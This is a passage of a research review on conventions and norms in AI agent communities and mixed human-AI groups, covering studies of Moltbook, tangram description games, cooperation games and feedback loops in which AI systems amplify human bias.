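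Many of the agents had human help. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts operating the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that journalists found a person could post directly as any agent. Li tried to distinguish human prompting from automatic posting by the timing of posts. An agent that OpenClaw activates on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person will post at irregular ones. Li's measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3.

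Li classes 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

Posting rhythm is an imperfect guide to whether a person is steering an agent. Unreliable hosting can make an automatic agent post erratically, and a person can schedule promotional posts at regular intervals. Li found no link between an agent's rhythm and either the promotional content of its posts or its owner's profile. The best evidence for using rhythm comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular rhythms were heavily over-represented among the first to return, as one would expect if people were watching over them. Even so, a steady rhythm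 shows only that nobody interrupted the agent, and its owner may still have assigned it a role, such as prophet.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that Moltbook agents learn from the site. They first compared each agent's most and least popular posts with the posts it wrote next. If agents responded to approval, their new posts would become more like their popular ones. They didn't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The researchers then compared the posts an agent wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post, taking 20 from each period. On average, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on, which the researchers call "interaction without influence". The result was much the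 same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

These tests compare the overall meaning of posts and the sequences of words in them. They would detect an agent that took up a new subject or changed its style. They could easily miss the small changes that make up conventions, such as an agent adopting one new greeting while still writing about the same subjects.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a nearly opposite conclusion from the activity of 148,000 agents in the site's first month. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of their forums and enforce those norms on outsiders. Enforcement would be important because it is a defining feature of social norms that the naming game lacks. But people often rebuke rule-breakers in forum posts, and a model trained on such posts can produce a rebuke before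 it has interacted with any other agent. To show that the agents had learned a norm from one another, researchers would need to find them enforcing a rule that originated on the site.

A third study suggests that a forum can acquire its own style through which agents join and stay, without any agent changing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 Moltbook forums for about 18 weeks. The forums' vocabularies grew apart, with the average difference between two forums rising from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means identical word use. Posts became measurably more alike within 12 of the forums and less alike within 8. If agents were adapting to their forums, long-standing members should have converged most, but they did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined (a similarity of 0.47, against 0.34 for a random other forum),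 and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer than those that didn't.

Sorting of this kind does seem to happen, but the figures could have other explanations. A first post in a forum about cryptocurrency will resemble the forum's other posts because it is about cryptocurrency, and the effect was largest in specialised forums like this. The agents' public profiles explained little of the resemblance, but the researchers could not see the private instructions that owners had written. An agent may also have read the forum before posting and adapted to its style at once, too quickly for this method to detect. The difference in how long agents stayed was also small, at 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

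*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* found a similar pattern in an earlier simulated society of chatbots. Without being told to, the chatbots engaged more with others that shared their language or wrote about similar things. The paper attributes this to the human writing they were trained on, in which people do the same.

None of this shows that the agents' habits differ from people's. People on Reddit also form cliques, reward posts that fit in and gradually leave when their own posts don't. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community (2026)*, which examines agents' claims about identity on Moltbook, had no comparison with a similar human forum and calls this its most important gap.

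### Copying on a shared wiki

The clearest evidence that agents take up one another's wording comes from a wiki that many agents edited. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) tracks 17 conventions, each a choice between two forms. Two involve names the agents coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a task. Seven involve near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon". Eight are typing choices, such as whether to put a comma in 1,234.

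The researchers compared what an agent wrote with what it could see on the page. Agents tended to write the form they saw, but an agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and one that saw only lowercase "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. The paper treats these exceptions as the agent's own habit, meaning what it would have written anyway. The same data can therefore be used to measure copying and the agents' shared prior separately.

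The probability of agreement was also 0.19 higher between agents working on the same page than between agents on different pages. A model that combines copying with the agents' own habits gave a difference of 0.15. A shared prior alone would make every page look much the same, so the differences between pages are good evidence of local transmission.

The transmission may still be shallow. An agent can copy what is on the page without retaining anything, so the convention might disappear if someone blanked the page. Moltbook raises the same difficulty, and researchers disagree about whether its agents have lasting memory. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the agents' features, while Li, Han and colleagues describe agents with no lasting memory of their own experiences. But a written page can outlast any of its editors, and human culture also depends on written records, though people usually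 remember some of it as well.

### The dispute over the word "culture"

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as humanlike beings. On this view, a language model, like the library and the printing press, is a way to reorganise and pass on what people have made. Crustafarianism fits this account well. Its prophets and scriptures are familiar from human religions, and its lobster comes from OpenClaw's emblem. Li also found that the site's most dramatic content came overwhelmingly from accounts with signs of human prompting.

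*From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* accepts the warning against treating agents as people but holds that their interactions deserve study in their own right. It draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that a language or a custom exists outside any one person and constrains everyone. By analogy, it defines an "artificial social fact" as a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents, that no single agent's behaviour can explain, and that then shapes the behaviour of other agents. The victory of M over Q meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only in part, because M shaped the choices of the original agents, but no new agents joined and adopted it.

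The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Human writing supplied the variation on the wiki, including both "deadline" and "horizon", while the agents did some of the transmission and selection, as their copying helped to decide which word prevailed on a given page. Researchers in cultural evolution define culture as information that individuals acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. By that definition, the wiki has a little culture. Anyone who thinks culture also requires shared meaning, or members who care about it, will say that the wiki has none, and counting words cannot settle that disagreement.

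### How to tell shared training from transmission

It is easier to determine whether agents pass habits to one another, though observation alone is seldom enough. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that, in observational data on networks, it is generally impossible to separate the influence of others from the tendency to connect with others who are similar. Experimenters can separate the two because they control what each agent sees.

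The agents in an online forum might all end their apologies with "What would put this right?" The first test is to have fresh copies of the same models, with the same instructions but no access to the forum, write apologies. If the copies use the question as often, shared training is enough to explain it. The comparison must include some practice at the task, because the Q and M game shows that a preference can be undetectable on the first turn and strong by the tenth.

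If the isolated copies don't use the question, an experimenter can set up many new groups and plant it in a randomly chosen half. A lasting difference between the two halves would show that agents pass the wording on. The test is stronger if the planted wording is something no model would write unprompted, like the names agents coined on the wiki. The naming game with planted minorities comes close to this design.

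The experimenter could then delete the old apologies and see whether the agents keep using the question. This would show whether the agents retain the habit or it exists only in the written record. Replacing the agents one by one until all the originals were gone would show whether newcomers learn the habit from the agents already there. Using a different company's model for the replacements would make it harder to attribute the habit to a shared prior.

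Finally, researchers should have people write the same apologies. If people end them with the same question as often as the agents do, they already have the habit and would not be learning it from the agents.

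## Experiments with groups that mix people and AI agents

AI agents can settle on a convention among themselves, but people who join them are free to ignore it. If a team of 24 included three AI agents, the agents might pick up the way their colleagues write, but if it included eighteen, the six people might end up writing like the agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues varied the number of agents in a group to see whether the people or the agents would adapt.

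### One shape and forty rounds

All 24 players in a group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces that can resemble an animal or a person. In each round, the software paired players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their pay. A program calculated the score by turning each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. Sentences with the same meaning score close to 1. After 40 rounds, Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all the players' final sentences.

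The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can also process images. The human players came from universities in China. They knew that any partner could be an AI agent, but not which partners were. Unlike in the naming game, the players had no list of options to choose from.

Without agents, agreement reached 0.695. It was 8.0% higher with three agents (12.5% of the group), 23.1% lower with eight (33.3%) and 14.5% lower with twelve (50%). With eighteen agents (75%), it was 0.725. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, while a middling number work against the people's way of describing the figure without replacing it. They also conclude that a large majority of agents gets the people to adopt the agents' way of describing the figure.

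Some of this pattern could appear even if people and agents had no effect on one another. The agreement score averages over all 276 pairs in a group, including pairs of agents. With eighteen agents, 153 of those pairs (55%) consist of two agents and only 15 of two people. Agents write similar sentences from the start, so a group can score highly simply because most of its members are agents. Suppose that neither side ever influences the other, and that the similarity is always 0.695 between two people's final sentences, 0.9 between two agents' and 0.4 between a person's and an agent's. The last two figures are invented.

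| Agents in the group | Measured agreement | Agreement in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.725 | 0.69 |

The example reproduces the dip and the recovery, but not the rise with three agents. The agreement scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a majority of agents persuades people.

The better evidence from Chen and colleagues is how far each player moved towards the other side's initial sentences. With three agents in the group, the agents moved further on average than the people (0.82 against 0.58), although three agents are too few to be sure. In the groups with eight or more agents, the people moved further.

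### From rabbits to triangles

The groups also ended up writing different things. In the group with three agents, the lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with eighteen, it was "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated each sentence from 0 to 1 for how far it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with eighteen. Ratings were also lower in the group with eighteen for describing an action (zero, compared with 0.39) and for treating the figure as a whole (0.35, compared with 0.69). Two other models produced the same pattern.

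These averages cover everyone's sentences in the last five rounds, and in the second group people wrote only a quarter of them. But if the overall average was 0.05, the people's own average was at most 0.20. Unless those six people happened to see triangles from the start, most of them must have stopped describing rabbits.

Agents affected the wording of descriptions before they affected the ideas. Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and compared how often agents and people had used each word when it was new. In the group with eight agents and sixteen people, the agents' score was 60.7%. This score adjusts for the numbers of agents and people, although the paper describes it as the agents' share of the final words. A score of 50% would mean that a typical agent and a typical person used the words equally often, so 60.7% means that a typical agent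 used them about one and a half times as often. Agents therefore accounted for about 44% of the early uses.

A similar score for ideas, based on clusters of related descriptions, was only about 36% in the same group. For example, a person might still see a rabbit but start to call it asymmetrical. With twelve agents, the agents' score for ideas rose above their score for words, and with eighteen it reached 100%.

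### Why people moved towards the agents

The agents had a shared prior. Their first sentences, written before they had met anyone, were much more alike than people's. The agents also changed less from round to round. People copied their partners more in the first 20 rounds and then became more settled. So a person might meet one human partner who saw a rabbit, another who saw a dancer, and several agents that all listed triangles. Triangles would be the safest guess for the next round, even if no agent was trying to lead the group.

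After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner had been human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered willingness by 0.46 points, other things being equal. Willingness was higher when the description resembled the person's own, and when it was close to the group's average, which Chen and colleagues interpret as pressure to conform. In the group with eighteen agents, people were instead more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. Yet they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did, so they seem to have followed a convention they didn't much like.

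This account of conformity overcoming resistance is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence for the reversal comes from six people, and the increase in conformity pressure between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). People also had to guess from the sentences who was an AI, so a dislike of geometric descriptions would look the same as a dislike of AI.

Chen and colleagues tested the other half of the mechanism by changing the agents while keeping their number at eight. Instructing agents to imitate their partners hardly changed agreement and reduced the agents' influence on ideas. Instructing them to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6% but more than doubled their influence on ideas relative to their influence on words. Using a smaller, weaker version of the model raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725. Its sentences varied too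 much from round to round for people to converge on them, so people converged on one another instead.

The stubborn agents resembled a committed minority and made up a third of the group, well above the tipping point in Centola and colleagues' experiment, but they failed to bring the group together. One reason may be that sentences can match in part, while names either match or don't. A person who writes about an asymmetrical rabbit earns something from both kinds of partner, and so has less need to choose between them.

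### One group for each number of agents

The numbers of human players were 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6, exactly enough to fill one group of 24 at each share of agents. The three altered versions had 16 people each, again enough for one group. The experiment therefore consisted of eight groups.

Chen and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less for the rise with three agents and for both dips, but they calculated these from differences among players in the same group, who had spent 40 rounds copying one another. If an early player happens to write something catchy, agreement rises across the whole group. The p-values are good evidence that these particular groups differed, but they can't establish that the number of agents caused the difference, because nobody knows how much two groups with the same make-up would have differed.

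The gap of 0.16 in agreement scores between the all-human group and the group with eight agents could be due to chance, depending on how much the scores of identical groups vary. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, two identical groups would differ by at least 0.16 about one time in six. If the standard deviation were 0.03, a gap that large would almost never occur. Identical groups can reach different outcomes, as the Claude groups did in the naming game.

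The experiment also used only one shape and one family of models, with three agents in one group and six people in another. The players were at Chinese universities and wrote in English, so those less sure of their English might have copied a fluent partner more readily. The agents were present until the game ended, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have kept describing such figures as triangles without them.

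### The same difference in pairs

A separate experiment supports some of the findings. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used ten tangrams and GPT-5, a model from a different company. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described a tangram and the other tried to pick it out of a grid. Then they swapped roles. Each tangram came up five times, so the partners could develop a name for it.

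| Pair | Correct picks, first ten rounds | Correct picks, last ten rounds | Words per description, last ten rounds | Purely analogical descriptions | Descriptions mixing analogy and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 68% | 13% |
| Two AI agents | 56% | 99% | 56 | 5% | 57% |
| A person and an AI agent | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 24% | 52% |

Pairs of people soon shortened their descriptions to names such as "leaping dancer". Pairs of agents also learned to understand each other almost perfectly, but they used long descriptions that nearly always included shapes and angles. Pairs of one person and one agent improved slowly and did worst. The person often proposed a short name that the agent then failed to use.

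Jones and colleagues next instructed GPT-5 to write short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as brief as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. The mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people, and the partners repeated each other's words less. A description such as "leaping dancer" doesn't help a partner who can't see a dancer in the figure, and Jones and colleagues conclude that matching someone's style is not enough if the two partners see different things.

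This experiment had dozens of pairs of each kind, so luck in a single group can't explain the results. That makes it more credible that human and machine habits really differ, which is the first step in the chain of influence. The habit also seems to depend partly on set-up, since a few lines of instructions raised the share of purely analogical descriptions in mixed pairs from 24% to 53%. Mixed pairs had difficulty, which is consistent with the poor agreement in Chen and colleagues' middle groups. But pairs have no majority, so the experiment can't test whether a large number of agents would win people over.

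### Sharing with bots

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) asked whether people extend norms of sharing to machines, using five studies with 7,917 people. Sharing costs people money, unlike calling a figure a triangle. The main experiment predates ChatGPT, and its machines were simple players labeled "Bot" and shown with a picture of a robot.

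One player, the helper, decides whether to split some money equally with a player who has none. A third player, the punisher, can pay to take away half the money of a helper who doesn't share. A fourth player then sees what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to entrust to that player. The game therefore includes both disapproval and reputation.

Among helpers, 86% shared with a person and 59% shared with a bot. Punishers acted against 48% of the helpers who refused to share with a person, but only 27% of those who refused to share with a bot. Sharing with a person raised trust in the helper by 54 percentage points, while sharing with a bot raised it by 36. Punishing a helper who had refused to share with a person raised trust in the punisher by 21 points, compared with 5 points when the helper had refused a bot. People seem to have applied the familiar norm of sharing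 to bots, but more weakly. They were less lenient toward bots that refused to share with people, punishing 42% of them, compared with 48% of the people who refused, a difference that could be due to chance.

Makovi and colleagues thought people might be unsure what others expected of them in this new situation. In one study, they told participants that 93% of people in an earlier study had said helpers should share, and the trust that bots earned by sharing with people rose from 44 to 55 points. In another study, a similar message raised the trust that people earned by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points. Neither effect appeared in the other study, and both analyses left out participants who disbelieved the message. These results give only moderate support to the idea that people hold back because they are unsure of the norm.

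### One programmed player among three people

If people feel less obliged towards machines, a single machine might weaken cooperation in a whole group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested this with a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 100 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. A player who puts in a token gets back only 0.375 of it, so each player does best by keeping everything. But if everyone puts in everything, each player ends the round with 150 tokens.

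Every group had three people and one simple program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or gave the group's average from the round before. After each round, players saw only the total in the pot.

The label made almost no difference to contributions, which began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as they usually do in this game. People in groups with an "AI" gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. This calculation treats the 236 participants as independent, although they played in about 80 groups. Even so, the difference would very probably stay within five tokens unless contributions within a group were strongly correlated (above roughly 0.4).

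Mutzner and colleagues also asked about expectations, which few of these experiments do. People rated contributions of zero as very inappropriate and contributions of 50 or more as appropriate. The typical participant believed that others had given 40.8 tokens (the true figure was 41.0) and that others thought one should give 45.6. These are the empirical and normative expectations in Bicchieri's account of norms, and neither depended noticeably on the label. In a final one-off game with a member of their old group, people who had contributed more were more likely to cooperate, regardless of the label. People with an "AI" in the group did say slightly less often that they had aligned their behaviour with what the others expected, but this was the one difference among several questions about the group's atmosphere.

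The norm persisted in groups that included an AI, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI could change it. The program's strategy had no clear effect either, even though one version gave everything, adding 100 tokens to the pot each round, and another gave nothing. People couldn't tell who had given what, and the program was only one of four players. The main statistical model also controls for how much the others gave in the previous round, which would hide some of the program's influence.

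### Competing with generous machines

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people competed directly with AI agents. Across three studies, 975 people played in groups of 15, each with five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on the language model GPT-4o.

1. The software gives a selector 10 points and two randomly chosen candidates.
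2. The selector sends both candidates the same question, such as how many points they would return, and reads their replies.
3. The selector gives the 10 points to one candidate or keeps them. Points given away triple to 30.
4. Each candidate decides how many of the 30 to return if chosen.
5. All three players see one another's decisions.

In the first study, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4, although nobody had instructed the bots to be generous. The bots were also more consistent, kept their promises better and wrote replies more than twice as long. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds where one was available.

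When the researchers hid the bots' identity, selectors missed all this. They chose human candidates in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. They expected 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from bots, so they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people. The error grew with time. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, reports from the same experiment that by the last round selectors expected 13.7 points from human candidates who were returning 9.7.

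In the second study, half of the groups had icons that identified the bots. In the first two rounds, selectors in those groups chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, although they didn't expect bots to return less. Experience then reversed this preference, and in the second half of the game they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. In the third study, which had 18 rounds instead of ten, selectors came to prefer bots even without icons identifying them. But by then, selectors who couldn't tell bots from people were also keeping their points more often.

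Human candidates did not become more generous, although they could read the bots' replies and see what the bots returned. People in groups with hidden bots returned about 0.9 points less than people in all-human groups. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with an increase of at most about 0.7 points. Human candidates also made little attempt to write like the bots. When the bots were identifiable and selectors began choosing people less often, human candidates returned less in the second half of the game and so kept more each time they were chosen. Candidates in the all-human groups did the same, so the decline should not be attributed to the bots.

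Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so a generous person could improve only the reputation of human candidates as a group. The giver would bear the cost but share the benefit with the other four human candidates. In an office where colleagues know one another by name, a person would have more to gain from matching a machine's generosity.

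Cooperative bots may even make some people more deceptive. In *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (2026), people played a competitive rating game modelled on online marketplaces, either with four other people or, without knowing it, with four bots. When the bots were more cooperative, people got better results, but more of them used deceptive strategies. When the bots were less cooperative, people behaved more helpfully or neutrally, apparently to keep the ratings useful. People responded to the incentives the bots created rather than copying the bots.

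### When it matters that people know

Identifying the bots changed people's choices in Jiang and colleagues' game, while an AI label had no detectable effect in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game. One difference is that selectors in the first game chose between individuals and saw what each would have returned, so an icon identifying the bots let them learn about people and bots separately. Players in the public goods game saw only one total and did not choose partners, so the label could matter only if they disliked cooperating with a machine in principle.

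Some people do seem to contribute less to a group with machines in it, at least when they think all their partners are machines. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-round public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Those players contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens a round, even though they saw only the group's total. So Mutzner and colleagues' use of totals can't be the whole reason their label had no effect.

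The number of machines may be the more important difference. When Makovi and colleagues told players that only one or two of their partners were machines, contributions were no lower than in all-human groups, plausibly because a contribution still benefits somebody as long as one partner is human. That would also fit the 2023 experiment, where money given to a bot helped nobody. The comparison with all-human groups was exploratory, though, and used only totals. Neither experiment tested a mixed group with one machine whose contribution everyone could see.

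Even in groups where all the partners were supposedly machines, the reluctance depended on the rules. It persisted when players could see each partner's contribution and when they could either reward or punish one another, but there was no longer a clear gap when they could do both.

Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on research in which people were less trusting and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they weren't sure. Chen and colleagues, whose players were unsure throughout, argue that concealing which participants are agents removes a resistance that protects human conventions. They may be right, but their experiment didn't compare groups with and without labels identifying the agents.

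Hiding which participants are machines may affect norms most by changing what people believe about one another. Selectors in Jiang and colleagues' unlabelled groups came to overestimate people's generosity, and labels largely prevented this. On Bicchieri's account of norms, such a belief could in principle strengthen a norm of generosity without anyone consciously imitating the machines. In this game, however, human candidates gave no more, and in the longest games the selectors with the least accurate beliefs were the most likely to keep their points rather than trust anyone.

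## Experiments on feedback loops between human and AI judgements

The AI agents in mixed groups acquired their tendencies in training, much of which draws on human judgements. If training exaggerates a slight human tendency and people then learn the exaggerated version, each round of the human–AI feedback loop could make the tendency stronger. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this idea in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

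### A slight tendency to see sadness

Glickman and Sharot showed each of 50 people 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from an existing series of 50 that changes in small steps from a sad to a happy photograph of the same person, so the right answer could be calculated for every set. For each set, they made another by replacing each face with one equally far towards the other emotion, so exactly half the sets were more sad.

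They measured bias as

Bias = (1/n) × ΣCᵢ − 0.5

where n is the number of answers and Cᵢ is 1 for "more sad" and 0 for "more happy". Someone with no bias scores 0, and someone who always answers "more sad" scores 0.5. The participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, which gives 0.5308 − 0.5 = 0.0308, or about three extra "more sad" answers in a hundred. More than half of this came from the first quarter of the trials, when the share was 56.72%. Over the rest it was 51.87%.

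Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half sad and half happy. It classified 65.33% of them as more sad, a bias of 0.1533, which was five times the human bias.

### Why the network exaggerated the bias

To find the cause, the researchers trained the same kind of network on other labels.

| Labels used in training | Labels that were right | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
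|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| People's answers | 63% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Training adjusts a network to match as many labels as possible. When the labels are random, the network can't predict them from the faces, so it does best by always answering "more sad", even if only 53% of the labels are "more sad". This matches 53% of the labels, whereas answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²). When the labels are nearly all correct, the network can predict almost every label from the faces, and leaning towards "more sad" would reduce the number of matches. People's answers fall between these two cases because people often got the sets wrong.

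A rough calculation, which treats both the sadness of the sets and people's errors as normally distributed, suggests that the network's weaknesses also contributed to the exaggeration. A perfect learner would classify a set as more sad whenever people did so more often than not, and would therefore classify about 58% of sets that way. But the network got only 66% of the new sets right. A learner that judges faces that poorly has to rely more on the majority answer, and should classify about 65% of sets as more sad, almost exactly the share that the network did. A better network or more data would therefore still have exaggerated people's bias, but probably by less.

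Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) derive a related result in *When majority rules, minority loses*. When one group outnumbers another in the data, standard training tends to produce a predictor that has learned only the majority's traits. Learning the minority's traits takes additional training, and they calculate a minimum for how much.

### What people learned from the network

Fifty new participants judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more. After each answer they saw the network's answer to the same set and could change their own. When the two differed, they switched 32.72% of the time. (People who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer switched 3.97% of the time.)

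Switching might only reflect deference, so Glickman and Sharot concentrated on the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's. These also drifted towards "more sad", from 50.72% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.44% in the last, with an average of 56.3%. People's measured bias rose from −0.001 when alone to an average of 0.063 with the network. By the end it was 0.114, about three-quarters of the network's own bias.

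The small overall bias these fifty participants showed at first had faded with practice, so the network gave them a new bias rather than amplifying one they already had. The amplification appears when their bias is compared with that of the first fifty people, which was 0.031. The researchers had told the participants that the AI was trained for the task, and someone who repeatedly hears "more sad" from a supposedly competent partner has some reason to move their own threshold. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning the bias could be perfectly rational.

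For comparison, the researchers built a chain in which people replaced the network. These people looked at 100 sets alongside the first group's answers, then judged ten new sets each. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not reliably different from 53.08%. Another fifty people then saw those answers presented as their partner's. In two further versions, the researchers presented the network as a person or people as an AI.

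| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" above baseline | Switched when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.72% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 16.84% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.84% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11.27% |

The label affected whether people deferred immediately much more than the answers did. What people learned over time depended on both, but more clearly on the answers. A person can therefore defer to a machine constantly and still pick up little bias from it if its answers are only slightly skewed.

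The human chain is weak evidence that people are worse than machines at spreading bias. The human partners had a bias of less than 5 points and the network had a bias of 15, so participants had about three times as much bias to learn from the network. The experiment did not include a group of people with a strong shared prejudice, who might spread bias just as effectively as the network.

### Moving dots and financial managers

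In another task, 100 dots moved across the screen for a second, and 120 people estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. The participants had no measurable bias at first. The researchers programmed three "AI" partners. One was always right, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made equally large random errors in both directions. On each trial, people saw the partner's estimate only after giving their own and deciding how much weight the partner's should have, so they could not copy it.

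People's estimates were 0.62 points too high at the start and 2.66 points too high with the biased AI partner. Another fifty people spent five blocks with only that partner, and their estimates drifted by about 5 points, a fifth of the partner's bias. The same process can also make people more accurate. With the accurate partner, the average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a five-block version it fell by 3.55 points.

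People seemed largely unaware of the biased partner's effect. They reported that the accurate partner had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced them equally. That calculation is fragile because it compares a shift in one direction with a reduction in error, and one of its two versions divides by a starting bias close to zero. However, people also didn't report being influenced significantly more by the biased partner than by the random one, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates.

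The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from written descriptions. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. One hundred participants repeatedly saw six faces, of men and women who were White, Asian or Black, and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half then looked at the generated images for a total of two and a half minutes, seeing three at a time for a second and a half. The other half looked at abstract patterns.

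After participants saw the AI images, the share of their choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the comparison group, which saw patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect was about 7 points, though the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 13. A follow-up with a slightly different task also found the effect. Because the comparison group saw only patterns, the experiment can't separate the effect of AI images from that of any similar set of pictures. A folder of real photographs with 85% White men might have had the same effect. The program differs from such a folder in how many images it produces, which Glickman and Sharot put at millions a day.

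### Only once round the loop

Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on the people whom the first had changed. Their figures give some idea of what might have happened. Let *A* be the factor by which training multiplies a bias, and *U* the fraction of the AI's bias that people take on. A bias *b* then becomes

b′ = A × U × b

after one lap. The bias grows if A × U is greater than 1 and dies away if it is less.

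In the face experiment, A was about 5 and U, averaged over the session, was about 0.41, so their product was about 2 and the bias rose from 3.1 points to 6.3. If both numbers stayed the same, two more laps would take it to 13 and then 26 points. With nearly correct labels, A was 1, and the same U would shrink a 3.1-point bias to 1.3 points and then 0.5. The perfect learner in the earlier calculation has an A of about 2.5, which would leave the bias almost unchanged each lap. So the bias could keep growing, but that depends on noisy human labels, a fairly poor learner and people who go on trusting it. They might well stop trusting it once it classified nearly every set as sad.

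Later work studies the full feedback loop with simulated people or with no people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models users and language models that learn from one another, and finds that feedback combined with too much trust can leave a whole population confident of something false. Variety of ideas declines before this happens. The paper looks for such a decline in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and finds some loss of conceptual diversity around the release of new model versions, which it treats as partial support. A new version may also attract different users or different tasks, so the timing alone can't show that people's ideas had narrowed.

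*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a feedback loop in which a model issues a report, one to three simulated people repeat it, and the model then reads the repetitions. More people repeat the report when the model is more confident. After three rounds, the model has read a lot of apparent agreement, all of which derives from its own first report. The simulated people follow a fixed rule, so whether real people would repeat the report in the same way remains untested.

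Other researchers retrain models on the output of earlier models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares this to iterated learning, a laboratory method in which each learner studies what the previous one produced, so that slight preferences shared by all the learners build up. Language models also have such preferences, such as favouring whatever is already frequent. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) applies retraining to judgements of quality. A model trained on reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference writes new reviews, which are mixed with the next year's official ones to train a successor. The paper avoids calling the official reviews "human" because their writers may have used AI. Peer review may therefore already contain a feedback loop between human and AI judgements, with no record of which judgements AI influenced.

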